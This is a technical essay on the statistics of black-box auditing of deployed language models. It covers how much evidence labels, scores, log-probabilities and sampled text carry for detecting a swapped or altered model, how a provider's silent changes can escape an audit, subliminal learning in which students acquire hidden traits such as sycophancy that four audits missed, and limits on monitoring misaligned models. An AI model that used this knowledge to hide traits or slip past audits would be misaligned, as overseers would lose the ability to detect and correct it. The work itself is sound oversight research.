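A one-bit flag can carry at most 0.693 nats of mutual information about which policy is running. With two equally likely policies, the flag carries 0.637 nats. The cap starts to matter when there are more than two candidates. After *n* labels, the auditor has one of at most $2^n$ possible records, so the verdicts can name at most $2^n$ different policies. With five labels and 1,000 equally likely candidates, an auditor picks the right one at most 3.2% of the time, whatever prompts they choose. Identifying every candidate reliably takes at least ten labels.

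Restricting a score to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't cap either quantity, because a score with enough decimal places could encode the entire response. Only the number of distinct values sets a cap. A score reported to two decimals has 101 possible values, which limits it to about 4.6 nats of mutual information. The bounded range limits only how far the mean can move for a given divergence.

### Choosing the bit when both policies are known

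A single bit per response can be nearly as good as the full text, or very much worse. An example from Pensia and colleagues has three responses, with probabilities

$$p=(\rho,\;\tfrac12-2\rho,\;\tfrac12+\rho),\qquad q=(0,\;\tfrac12,\;\tfrac12).$$

Let *p* be the reference policy and *q* the changed one, and set ρ = 0.01. The probabilities are then 0.01, 0.48 and 0.51 under *p*, and 0, 0.50 and 0.50 under *q*.

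One possible bit reports whether the response is the first or the third, the two that are more likely under the reference policy than under the changed one. This happens 52% of the time under the reference policy and 50% under the changed policy. This choice, known as Scheffé's test, preserves the full total variation of 0.02, so it is the best bit for an auditor who will see only one response. Another bit reports only whether the rare first response occurred, which has a probability of 1% under the reference policy and 0% under the changed policy.

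For an auditor who sees many responses, the ranking reverses. Suppose the two error probabilities may add up to at most 0.1. With the rare-response bit, the auditor needs 230 responses. If the rare response appears among them, the reference policy must be running; if it doesn't, the auditor flags the system. With Scheffé's bit, the auditor needs about 6,800 responses to distinguish 52% from 50%. In general, the number of responses needed grows as 1/ρ for the rare-response bit and as 1/ρ² for Scheffé's bit, which is on the order of 100 and 10,000 when ρ = 0.01.

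KL divergence gives no usable estimate for the better bit, because KL(reference ‖ changed) is infinite even though the decisive response is rare. Sample-size results therefore use the *Hellinger distance*, whose square is

$$d_h^2(p,q)=\sum_y\left(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)}\right)^2.$$

The squared Hellinger distance is the same in both directions and never exceeds 2. A response that is impossible under one policy adds at most its probability under the other. In the example, the squared distance is 0.0103 for full responses, 0.0100 for the rare-response bit and 0.0004 for Scheffé's bit. *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026) shows that KL stays within a constant factor of this squared distance exactly when the responses that are more than four times as likely under the first distribution as under the second do not contribute too much to KL. In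 the example, the rare response contributes an infinite amount.

The affinity of two distributions is $1-\tfrac12 d_h^2$, which equals $\sum_y\sqrt{p(y)q(y)}$. For *n* independent responses, the affinity is the *n*th power of the affinity for one. It is an upper bound on the smallest achievable sum of errors, and an inequality in Canonne's note uses it to give a lower bound too. The number of responses an auditor needs is therefore proportional to $1/d_h^2$, up to a constant factor. In the four-response example with full responses, the affinity is 0.905, so an auditor who wants the errors to add up to at most 0.1 needs at least 9 responses and never more than 24.

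Hellinger distance ignores the order of the policies, so it is less suitable when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose the reference policy never gives harmful answers and the changed policy gives them 1% of the time. An auditor who flags the system at the first harmful answer makes no false alarms and catches the change with 90% probability in 230 responses. If the policies are swapped, the auditor has to flag a system because harmful answers are missing, and holding false alarms to one in 10,000 takes 917 responses. The Hellinger distance is the same in both cases. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) uses such a pair to show that the usual formula can overstate the number of responses needed, and replaces it with one based on mutual information. When the auditor must do better than a blind guess by some constant factor,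 the number of responses is proportional to the initial uncertainty about which policy is running, divided by the information in one response. If the prior probability of a change is 1% in the running example, the uncertainty is 0.056 nats and each full response provides 0.0033, so the ratio is about 17.

#### The reverse data processing inequality

Scheffé's bit shows how many extra queries a poorly chosen bit can require. A well-chosen bit increases the number of queries by at most a factor of order log *n*, where *n* is the number needed with full responses. This bound follows from what Pensia and colleagues call a *reverse data processing inequality*, which guarantees that a suitable interface preserves at least a certain share of the squared Hellinger distance.

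The suitable bit reports whether the ratio *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) exceeds a cutoff. If a large share of the distance comes from responses that one policy makes at least twice as likely as the other, a cutoff at two preserves a constant fraction of the distance. Otherwise, the distance comes from many small differences, which can be grouped by size, with each group's upper limit twice that of the one before. Only about log(1/$d_h^2$) groups matter, so at least one contributes at least an average share of the total, and the cutoff is placed at that group. This can lose a logarithmic factor, which is unavoidable for some pairs of policies.

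Allowing *D* possible values per response instead of two reduces the extra factor to (log *n*)/*D*, and once *D* reaches log *n*, only a constant factor remains. If full text would need 1,000 responses, log *n* is about 7, so a seven-point grade with well-placed boundaries is as good as the text up to that constant. The theorem shows how the required number of responses grows, but the constants in its proof are too large for planning the size of an audit (the general bound for Hellinger distance has a factor of 1,800).

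Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, sharpen the result. They prove that log *n* is enough for any prior probability of a change, provided the permitted error is at most a sixteenth of that prior, and that no better general bound exists. The older bound used a larger logarithm when a change was unlikely beforehand. With *n* = 1,000 and a prior of 1%, it used the logarithm of 100,000. They also show that an auditor who uses the same well-chosen bit throughout needs at most about four times as many responses as one who changes the bit in response to earlier observations. This concerns only how the auditor summarizes responses from two known distributions, so it doesn't limit the value of choosing new prompts.

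Their reverse inequality covers total variation and all Hellinger-type divergences, but not KL. The proof requires a divergence that grows at most linearly with the probability ratio when that ratio is large. KL grows faster, so a few responses with very large ratios can dominate it.

The best bit can also fail when the reference system differs slightly from what the auditor assumed. Suppose the auditor in the three-response example has chosen the rare-response bit, but a small settings change has turned the rare response into the third one, so the real reference probabilities are 0, 0.48 and 0.52. The bit is now always zero under both policies, and the auditor flags every honest system. Scheffé's bit still equals one 52% of the time under the reference policy and 50% under the other. Pensia and colleagues construct a similar case. They also show that if the auditor knows how large such deviations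 can be, and they are less than half the total variation between the two policies, a bit designed for the worst case again increases the number of queries by only a logarithmic factor.

### Many candidates

The favorable result for single bits applies only when there are two policies to tell apart. An auditor of a suspicious reseller may have a list of *M* reasonably different models that could be running. With full responses, the number of responses needed grows only as log *M*, because the auditor can reuse the same responses to compare every pair of candidates. If the auditor gets only one bit per response, a bit that separates the first candidate from the second may be useless for separating the first from the third.

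Pensia and colleagues describe a knockout tournament as a way around this. The auditor compares two candidates with a bit suited to that pair, discards the loser, and tests the winner against the next candidate with fresh responses. After *M* − 1 rounds one candidate remains, and the auditor has used on the order of *M* log *M* responses. For some families of policies, no method can do substantially better, because the number of responses must grow at least in proportion to *M*, even when the auditor adapts each bit to everything seen so far. The limit of $2^n$ policies after *n* bits would allow 1,000 candidates after ten bits, but such families require on the order of 1,000 bits.

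A fixed bit is even worse. If the auditor applies one pass/fail rule to every response to the same prompt, the only thing that distinguishes the candidates is their flag rate. Among *M* rates between 0 and 1, at least two must be within a Hellinger distance of order 1/*M*, and telling those two apart takes on the order of *M*² responses. This holds for every family of candidates, not just for specially constructed ones. For 1,000 models, the three growth rates give about 7, 1,000 and 1,000,000 responses, before constants. An auditor with a long list of suspects therefore has a much stronger reason to insist on full text than one checking for a single known substitute.

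### Detecting a difference and measuring it

Measuring the size of the policy divergence is harder than detecting that it exists. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a particular response 1% of the time. If that response does not appear in 460 responses, the auditor can flag the system with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But the divergence is 0.082 nats if the changed policy gives that response one time in a million and 0.220 nats if it gives it one time in a trillion. The auditor would need millions of responses to tell these two cases apart from text alone. In general, KL can depend on events too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, while a test for a difference can rely on events common enough to see.

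## What common interfaces discard

An interface can hide common differences as well as rare ones. Suppose that on a 100-question benchmark, the reference policy answers each of the first 50 questions correctly 99% of the time and each of the last 50 correctly 1% of the time, and the changed policy does the reverse. Each question separates the policies by 4.5 nats, so a single answer is almost enough to identify the policy, and the whole benchmark provides about 450 nats. But the total scores of the two policies have exactly the same distribution, with an average of 50%. An auditor who receives only the total gets no evidence about which policy is running, however many times they run the benchmark.

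Real changes rarely cancel this neatly, but a total can still lose most of the difference. Suppose the reference policy has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, and an update raises that chance to 60% on 60 questions and lowers it to 40% on the other 40. The separate results have a divergence of 2.04 nats per run of the benchmark. The expected score moves from 50 to 52, and the total retains about 0.08 nats, or 4% of that divergence. By Stein's estimate, an auditor who wants a 1% miss probability needs three runs with the separate results and about 55 with the totals.

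If an auditor sends one prompt repeatedly and marks each response pass or fail, adding up the results loses no information about which policy is running. The number of passes is a sufficient statistic because the order of independent marks is irrelevant. Adding up results from different questions loses information when the policies differ by different amounts or in different directions on those questions. Whoever computes the total can easily avoid this loss by reporting the separate results.

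Published benchmark scores are usually totals, which can be very similar for different models. Cai and colleagues compared several open models with quantized copies. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% and its quantized copy 77.84%, while Gemma-2-9b scored 71.86% and its copy 71.89%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the quantized Llama scored higher than the original, 33.21% to 29.55%. These totals don't show whether an original and its copy get the same questions right. A provider that keeps its temperature setting secret can also blame a low score on that setting.

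### Checking a design before sending a query

An auditor can sometimes find out in advance that a design will fail. In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a check for this, which they call an identifiability audit. They want to know whether a model changes its answer to a logic question when, and only when, the facts require it.

Each question gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A separate program works out the correct answer. Every question comes in three versions: the base version, a "target" version with an edit that changes the correct answer, and a "sham" version with an edit that doesn't. The model can write its choice, or the auditor can compare the probabilities the model gives to the three candidate answers. There are six ways to assign the three answers to the letters A, B and C. Three versions, two answer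 formats and six letter assignments make 36 combinations, or cells.

Luo and colleagues then write down seven policies as explicit rules. One behaves correctly everywhere. Of the six faulty ones, one always keeps its base answer, another changes its answer after any edit, and the rest depend on the letters or on the answer format. Because the policies are fixed rules, their answers in each cell can be worked out without a model. Luo and colleagues put policies into the same class if they give the same answers in all the cells the auditor will observe. The design identifies the property of interest exactly when no class contains both the correct policy and a faulty one.

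| What the auditor observes | Cells | Classes | Faulty policies that match the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base version only | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Base and target | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Base, target and sham | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The same, in both answer formats | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| The same, with all six letter assignments | 36 | 7 | 0 |
| Everything except the target version | 24 | 4 | 3 |

Two policies in the same class have an observed divergence of zero, so repeating the queries can't separate them. Adding cells of the wrong kind doesn't help much either. With 24 cells but no target version (last row of the table), three faulty policies are still indistinguishable from the correct one.

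Two well-chosen cells do better than those 24. For each faulty policy, Luo and colleagues list the cells where its answer differs from the correct policy's, then search for the smallest set of cells that includes at least one from every list. They find 26 sets of two, each pairing a target version that has a written answer with a sham version that has scored candidates, under suitable letter assignments. Two cells may not be enough to tell all the faulty policies apart, but the auditor only needs to rule them all out.

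Luo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 48 groups of questions. The models answered the base version correctly 62% of the time, but answered both the base and target versions correctly and kept their answer on the sham version only 32% of the time. In an earlier pilot, the same models answered the base version correctly in 232 cases. In those cases, they followed 17% of the target edits and kept their answer after 92% of the sham edits. They mostly behaved like the faulty policy that never changes its answer, which a test on base versions alone can't distinguish from the correct policy.

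The guarantee covers only the policies on the list. An eighth policy might match the correct one in every cell of a design that handles the other seven. The method also treats policies as deterministic, so it shows whether a design can work, but not how many queries a random system would require.

### Three interfaces and 290 small changes

Most interfaces preserve some of the difference. Chauvin and colleagues compared three of them on slightly altered models. They made 58 variants of each of five open models, which had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights, by training the model a little further on chat data, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to the weights. The smallest changes were training for a single step on one example and deleting one weight in every 1,024.

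For the log-probability interface, they sent the prompt "x", asked for one token and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. For the benchmark, they used 100 algebra questions from MMLU and marked each answer right or wrong. They compared accuracy on each question, which kept information that a total score would discard. For sampled text, they applied the test of Gao and colleagues to 50-token responses to 25 prompts. Each test used ten responses per prompt from each of the two systems.

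| Interface | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test, sent and received | Cost of one round an hour for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 48 | $0.14 |
| Right/wrong marks on 100 questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | about 220,000 | $332 |
| Sampled text | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | about 49,000 | $146 |

AUC is the area under the curve that plots a test's power against its false-alarm rate. It is also the probability that the test statistic is larger when an auditor compares an original with a variant than when the auditor compares two batches of responses from the same original. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

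A high AUC doesn't guarantee high power at the strict false-alarm rates needed to support an accusation. If the statistic were normally distributed with the same spread in both cases, an AUC of 0.915 would correspond to a power of 62% at a 5% false-alarm rate and 35% at a 1% rate. The figures in the table are also averages over variants whose changes differ greatly in size. For variants with deleted weights, Chauvin and colleagues looked for the smallest change that each method detected with an AUC of at least 0.9. The smallest detectable deletion was one weight in 1,024 with log-probabilities, one in 16 with the benchmark, and half the weights with sampled text.

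#### The test statistic and the noise

For log-probabilities, the statistic is the average gap between the two systems:

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|.$$

Here $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the mean log-probabilities of token *i* in the ten responses from each system, and *m* is the number of distinct tokens in the returned lists. A token missing from a response's list gets the lowest value on that list, because its true value can't be higher. To judge whether *S* is large, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the 20 responses into two groups of ten and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the original groups.

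The averaging is necessary because served log-probabilities are noisy. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the other requests in the batch slightly affect the computed numbers. Successive requests may also go to different processors. Chauvin and colleagues imitated this noise by mixing their prompts with random user traffic. Without the noise, one request to each system would expose any change in the returned numbers.

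Even a noisy log-probability can provide far more information than a sampled token. Suppose an update lowers a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.49. An auditor who sees only whether the token comes up needs about 39,000 responses to keep false alarms at 5% and misses at 1%. An auditor who sees the token's log-probability, which falls by 0.020, needs only four responses for the same error rates if the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.01 and independent between requests. The divergence is 0.0002 nats per sampled token and 2.04 nats per noisy log-probability.

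#### Why the table does not rank the interfaces by information

The benchmark used more than 4,000 times as many tokens as the log-probability test, and the text test used about 1,000 times as many. The AUC figures don't account for this difference, so they greatly understate the log-probability test's advantage per token. Its lead over the benchmark in AUC alone is uncertain because the two intervals overlap widely.

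The table also shows right/wrong marks doing better than text, which is consistent with the data processing inequality because the two tests used different answers. A mark is a function of an answer's text, so the best test on marks can't beat the best test on the full text of the same answers. The benchmark that produced the marks had more prompts and ran at a temperature of 0.1, while the text test ran at 1, where responses vary much more at random. The text test also compares responses by counting the positions at which their tokens match, which may miss much of what differs between them. The 0.670 is the result of one test on one set of prompts, so other tests on text could do better.

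A fair comparison of the interfaces would collect one set of responses with log-probabilities, derive the text and the marks from it, and apply the best available test to each of the three. Any remaining gap in the results would come from the information each interface discards.

### Classifiers that cannot tell a quantized model from its original

Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized copies. They used four models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B, with two quantized copies of each, and collected 10,000 training texts from every version. Four kinds of classifier produced 32 accuracy figures, all between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% for distinguishing models from different families and about 80% for distinguishing larger and smaller models in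 the same series.

Texts can carry evidence of which model wrote them even when a classifier's accuracy is near 50%. The best possible classifier, given a single text that is equally likely to come from either model, is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation between the two distributions of texts. A trained classifier can do no better, so its accuracy sets a lower limit on the total variation but no upper limit. The measurements were also too coarse to detect small differences, because each figure comes from 2,000 validation texts and has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. A total variation of 0.02 would raise the best possible accuracy only to 51%, which is within one standard error of chance, but an auditor could still detect the difference by pooling evidence from thousands of responses.

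The text may still contain usable evidence. When Cai and colleagues applied the test of Gao and colleagues to quantized models, its power stayed below 20% for the smaller models but was higher for the larger ones. That test pools many responses, while the classifiers use one text at a time. The prompts and temperature also differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason not to treat the classifiers' failure as a limit on every text-based audit.

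Comparing texts word for word is no better. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services, with the models set to always pick the likeliest token, and ran the same open models on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly. Legitimate differences in hardware and software can change some tokens, so an auditor who required identical text would flag every provider.

### How many interfaces return more than text

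In 2025, 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach (23%) returned log-probabilities. The share was higher when counted by company. Seven of the 11 providers in the March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues returned log-probabilities in some form, but two of the seven returned them only for the token the model had chosen. With those two, an auditor can't see how the remaining probability is spread over the alternatives.

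No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist, and the older ones go out of date quickly. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed Nebius as a provider that returned no log-probabilities, but later that year Chauvin and colleagues collected them from 36 Nebius endpoints. Providers can also restrict access without removing it. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own service.

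No one seems to have counted how much interfaces discard from reasoning traces, the intermediate text that many models write before their final answer. An auditor who receives the trace along with the answer has at least as much evidence as one who sees only the answer. If the provider instead returns a summary of the trace written by another model, that summary is a further interface, and the auditor sees only the differences between traces that it preserves.

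### When the discarded part does not matter

Losing most of the policy divergence can be acceptable. In the four-response example, the safe/harmful label preserves none of the 0.460 nats between the two policies, but it is all an auditor needs to estimate how often the system gives harmful answers. With 1,000 labels and a true rate of 10%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, and knowing which safe answers contained the marker would not reduce it. Labels from an accurate grader are therefore enough for a regulator enforcing a maximum harm rate, but useless to a customer who wants to know whether the provider has switched models.

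Errors in the labels are a more serious problem for the regulator. Suppose the grader mislabels 30% of the answers at random. It then labels 34% of responses harmful when the true rate is 10%. An auditor who knows the grader's error rate can correct for it by subtracting 30 percentage points and dividing by 0.4, but the correction raises the standard error to 3.7 points. Getting it back down to 0.95 points takes about 16 times as many responses.

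Whether an interface is adequate depends on the auditor's question. The divergence an interface discards may consist entirely of differences in style, but this is hard to know in advance.

### Subliminal learning

Differences in text that no reader would notice can affect another model that learns from it. In *subliminal learning*, a "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's outputs picks up a trait of the teacher that the outputs never mention. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, who gave a teacher a trait, such as a preference, and had it produce sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those sequences could acquire the trait, even after the researchers had removed every explicit reference to it, provided that both models had started from the same initial weights.

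The data processing inequality also applies here, because a fixed training procedure is itself an interface that turns data into a trained student. If a teacher with the trait and a teacher without it produced number sequences with the same distribution, the students trained on them would also have the same distribution, and neither group could show the trait more often. So if students reliably pick up the trait, the two teachers' sequences must differ. The difference per sequence can be tiny. At 0.001 nats per sequence, an auditor would need about 4,600 sequences to reduce the miss probability to 1%, but a training set of 10,000 sequences contains 10 nats.

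A safe/harmful classifier would label all of these sequences safe, and a human reader would too. This is a strong reason not to treat the discarded part as mere style, at least where companies train new models on the outputs of old ones, as they commonly do.

Madl shows that removing a forbidden word from the training data may not stop a student model from learning to produce it either. The teacher model favoured a company's name, and the student learned to match the teacher's token probabilities with that name left out. On prompts outside the training data, the student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier value.

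This happens because a language model computes each token's logit by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for that token, so tokens with similar vectors get similar logits. A teacher that favours the company's name will also give slightly more probability to tokens whose vectors are close to the name's. Training the student to copy those neighbouring tokens moves its internal state in the direction that raises the missing name's logit. When Madl altered the name's vector so that it no longer overlapped with its neighbours', the effect collapsed, while equally large random alterations left it intact.

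Tendencies that don't depend on a single word are harder to catch. Madl trained a student on a sycophantic teacher, one that agrees with users even when they are wrong, and removed the words that signal agreement or correction from the training target. The student still showed about 0.63 of the teacher's effect, and four audits missed it in two model families. An auditor looking for the company name, by contrast, can scan the finished student for tokens with unusually high probabilities.

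Madl also tested a way of predicting the transfer before any training. It compares the direction of the student's first update with the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when the teacher acquired its trait. In small networks that recognise digits, its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the amount of transfer. None of the screens Madl tried has been reliable for traits in real language models. The comparison also requires the teacher's weights from before and after it acquired the trait, which a black-box auditor doesn't have.

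These results do not show that every small divergence is dangerous. The company-name experiments gave the student the teacher's probabilities, which carry much more information than sampled text, and Madl tested sycophancy only when the training data included the triggering situation. A hidden regularity may never matter to someone who only reads a chatbot's answers, but an auditor who approves a model as a source of training data has more reason to worry about it.

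### Response time, length and other side channels

An auditor often learns more through side channels, which reveal information that the interface was not meant to provide. Even if a service returns only a label, the auditor can measure how long it took to respond. If the provider charges by the token, the bill also shows the length of the hidden response. By the chain rule, a side channel increases the total divergence by its average divergence conditional on the label.

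Suppose the labels have the same distribution under both policies, but response times average 2.0 seconds under the reference policy and 1.8 seconds under the changed one. If both sets of times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, each response time provides 0.08 nats of evidence. About 100 response times are then enough to detect the change with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 1% miss rate, while no number of labels would be enough.

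Response length can reveal changes that an otherwise sensitive test of the first token misses. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could save money at busy times by making the model more likely to stop early. Full responses would be shorter on average, but the first token and its log-probabilities would stay the same, so their one-token test would not detect the change. They expect such changes to be rare because most modifications also affect the first token. An auditor who already has the full text gains no information from a separate record of its length, which can be computed from the text.

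However, timing is weak evidence of a changed policy because it depends on more than the model. In a benchmark by Cai and colleagues, the same Llama model on the same type of processor took 65 milliseconds to produce its first token in an ordinary setup and 71 milliseconds inside a protected hardware environment. With 64 requests at once, the times were 68 and 79 milliseconds. An auditor who treated a slower response as proof of substitution would wrongly accuse a provider that had only improved its security. In the theorem, the servers are part of the interface, so the comparison is valid only if they are the same for both policies.

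### Wider access

The other way to recover discarded information is to give the auditor access to more of the system. An auditor who has the weights and all the settings can compute the probability of any chosen response directly, even if the response is too rare to appear in testing. Having the weights also lets the auditor probe the model's internal activity.

By January 2024, developers had let some outside auditors test their leading models, but as far as the public knew, these audits relied on black-box access and limited documents such as summary descriptions of the model. Casper and colleagues argued for more access and described two options beyond the usual black, grey and white boxes. "De facto white-box" access lets auditors run any analysis they like on the model without letting them copy its weights, which addresses the developer's fear of theft. "Outside-the-box" access covers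 information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code and internal test results. This information isn't a function of the model's responses, so a limit calculated from responses doesn't apply to an auditor who has it.

Casper and colleagues also note that a black-box auditor can't examine a system's input and output filters separately from the model. An auditor who receives only the weights has the reverse problem, because the weights don't contain the system prompt, the filters or the sampling settings. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that inspecting a model's internals can reveal harmful capabilities regardless of how the model is deployed. This helps an auditor find out what the model could do, but to find out what the deployed system does, the auditor still has to test that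 system or obtain its complete configuration.

Tlaie and Farrell described evaluation at the developer's own site as preferable but not yet feasible. In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic began something close to it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

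Five days after that announcement, METR published a review that shows how much even narrower access can matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, is unlikely, partly because the company's monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had taken on the work before the announcement, so they had the internal version of the report but not the employee-like access.

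The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A redacted report is an interface to which the theorem applies, so it can't contain more evidence about the company's systems than the full report does. The theorem doesn't establish which conclusion the missing evidence would support. Here the missing evidence suggested weaker safeguards, and a reader of the public version had no way to know that. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review itself. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their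 conclusions during its checks before publication.

The evaluators who received deeper access could tell the public less about their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

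Redaction on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Giving an evaluator more access therefore moves the interface without removing it, because everyone else still sees only the evaluator's report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to this arrangement because a field can't develop safety standards if outsiders have to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra also warns that talk of "auditing" is premature because there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Full access doesn't supply that method. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the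 October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

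## Choosing prompts adaptively

An auditor without deeper access can still use *adaptive probing*, which means choosing each prompt based on earlier observations. For example, a human tester will usually follow up an odd answer, and an automated auditor can do the same. Most of the limits discussed so far assume that the auditor fixes the prompts in advance. Adaptive probing can exceed a limit calculated for a fixed list of prompts, but the data processing inequality still applies.

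### The divergence of a transcript

The prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the observations $z_1,\dots,z_n$, taken in order, form the *transcript* of the audit. A prompt here includes any setting the auditor controls, such as the temperature. Let $D(x)$ be the observed divergence at prompt $x$, and suppose for now that the system has no memory of earlier prompts.

The auditor's strategy is a rule $a(x_t\mid h_{t-1})$, the probability of asking $x_t$ after the transcript so far, $h_{t-1}$. Under the reference policy, a complete transcript has probability

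$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} a(x_t\mid h_{t-1})\,P_Z(z_t\mid x_t).$$

Under the changed policy, $Q_Z$ replaces $P_Z$. The factors *a* stay the same, because the auditor doesn't know which policy is running and can react only to the transcript. They cancel when we divide one probability by the other. Taking the logarithm of the ratio and averaging over audits of the reference policy gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{transcript})=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}D(x_t)\Big]=\sum_x \mathbb{E}_P[N_x]\,D(x)\;\le\;n\,\max_x D(x),$$

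where $N_x$ is the number of times the auditor asks *x*. The auditor's choices contribute no evidence of their own. They only determine which observed divergences enter the sum.

This formula is a standard tool for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of that pick. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) derives it from the chain rule. The terms for the learner's own picks are zero because the learner chooses by the same rule in both cases. *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits* (2026) combines the formula with the data processing inequality, which applies to anything the learner computes from the whole interaction, including a final verdict.

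The formula therefore limits every possible strategy. An auditor who wants 5% false alarms and 1% misses needs a transcript divergence of at least 4.18 nats. If the most revealing prompt has an observed divergence of 0.01 nats, the audit takes at least 418 prompts, however the auditor chooses them.

If the interface erases the difference at every prompt, all the terms are zero and no strategy can recover it without another source of evidence. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) proves a similar result for learners that can request extra information as they go. If two worlds look statistically identical to a learner unless it checks the actual outcome, and a success in one is a failure in the other, then a learner that never checks has at least a 50% chance of doing badly in one of them.

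But "every prompt" is a strong condition. The safe/harmful label hides the marker in the answers to the chemical prompt, but it may still reveal a difference between the two systems at another prompt.

#### A limit that adaptive probing does defeat

Suppose the auditor has 100 prompts and reads full responses, and the two policies differ only on the chemical prompt, where their responses have a divergence of 0.460 nats. A fixed plan of 1,000 questions, ten for each prompt, gives a transcript divergence of 4.6 nats.

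Suppose the auditor asks each prompt once and then looks at the answer to the chemical prompt. If that answer is safe and plain, which is mild evidence of a change, the auditor uses the remaining 900 questions on that prompt. Otherwise, the auditor spreads them evenly across all the prompts. The reference policy gives a safe, plain answer 45% of the time, so the auditor asks the chemical prompt about 411 times on average, and the transcript divergence is 189 nats. The figure of 4.6 nats applies only to the fixed plan, but the general limit of 1,000 × 0.460 = 460 nats still holds.

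The transcript divergence of 189 nats is an average over audits with 901 answers to the chemical prompt and audits with only ten, so it doesn't imply a miss probability of $e^{-189}$. When the changed policy is running, the first answer fails to arouse suspicion 19% of the time, and in those audits the auditor does no better than under the fixed plan.

### When the auditor knows both policies

In that example, the auditor doesn't know in advance that the chemical prompt is the revealing one. An auditor who knew both policies could calculate $D(x)$ for every prompt before the audit, and no answer would change the result of that calculation. Hayashi (2008), in *Discrimination of two channels by adaptive methods*, proves that adaptive choice then gives no advantage in the long run. For two known channels without memory, under mild conditions, the best achievable miss probability at a fixed false-alarm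 rate falls roughly as

$$e^{-n\max_x D(x)},$$

and an auditor can achieve this rate by asking the single best prompt *n* times. In other words, Stein's lemma holds for adaptive audits with the best prompt's divergence in the exponent.

The transcript divergence is at most $n\max_x D(x)$, and the verdict's divergence can't exceed the transcript's. So if false alarms become rare, the miss probability can't fall faster than this bound allows. Hayashi shows by a further argument that tolerating more false alarms doesn't help, because the false-alarm rate approaches 100% if the miss probability falls faster than this rate.

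The result also applies to an auditor who wants to minimize the sum of the two error probabilities. Repeating one prompt is again optimal in the long run, but the best prompt may be different because a different measure of divergence determines how fast the sum falls.

Hayashi contrasts this with estimating an unknown quantity, where adaptive choice does help because the best question depends on the value the experimenter is trying to find. With two known candidates, the experimenter has no such value to find.

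### When there are only a few questions

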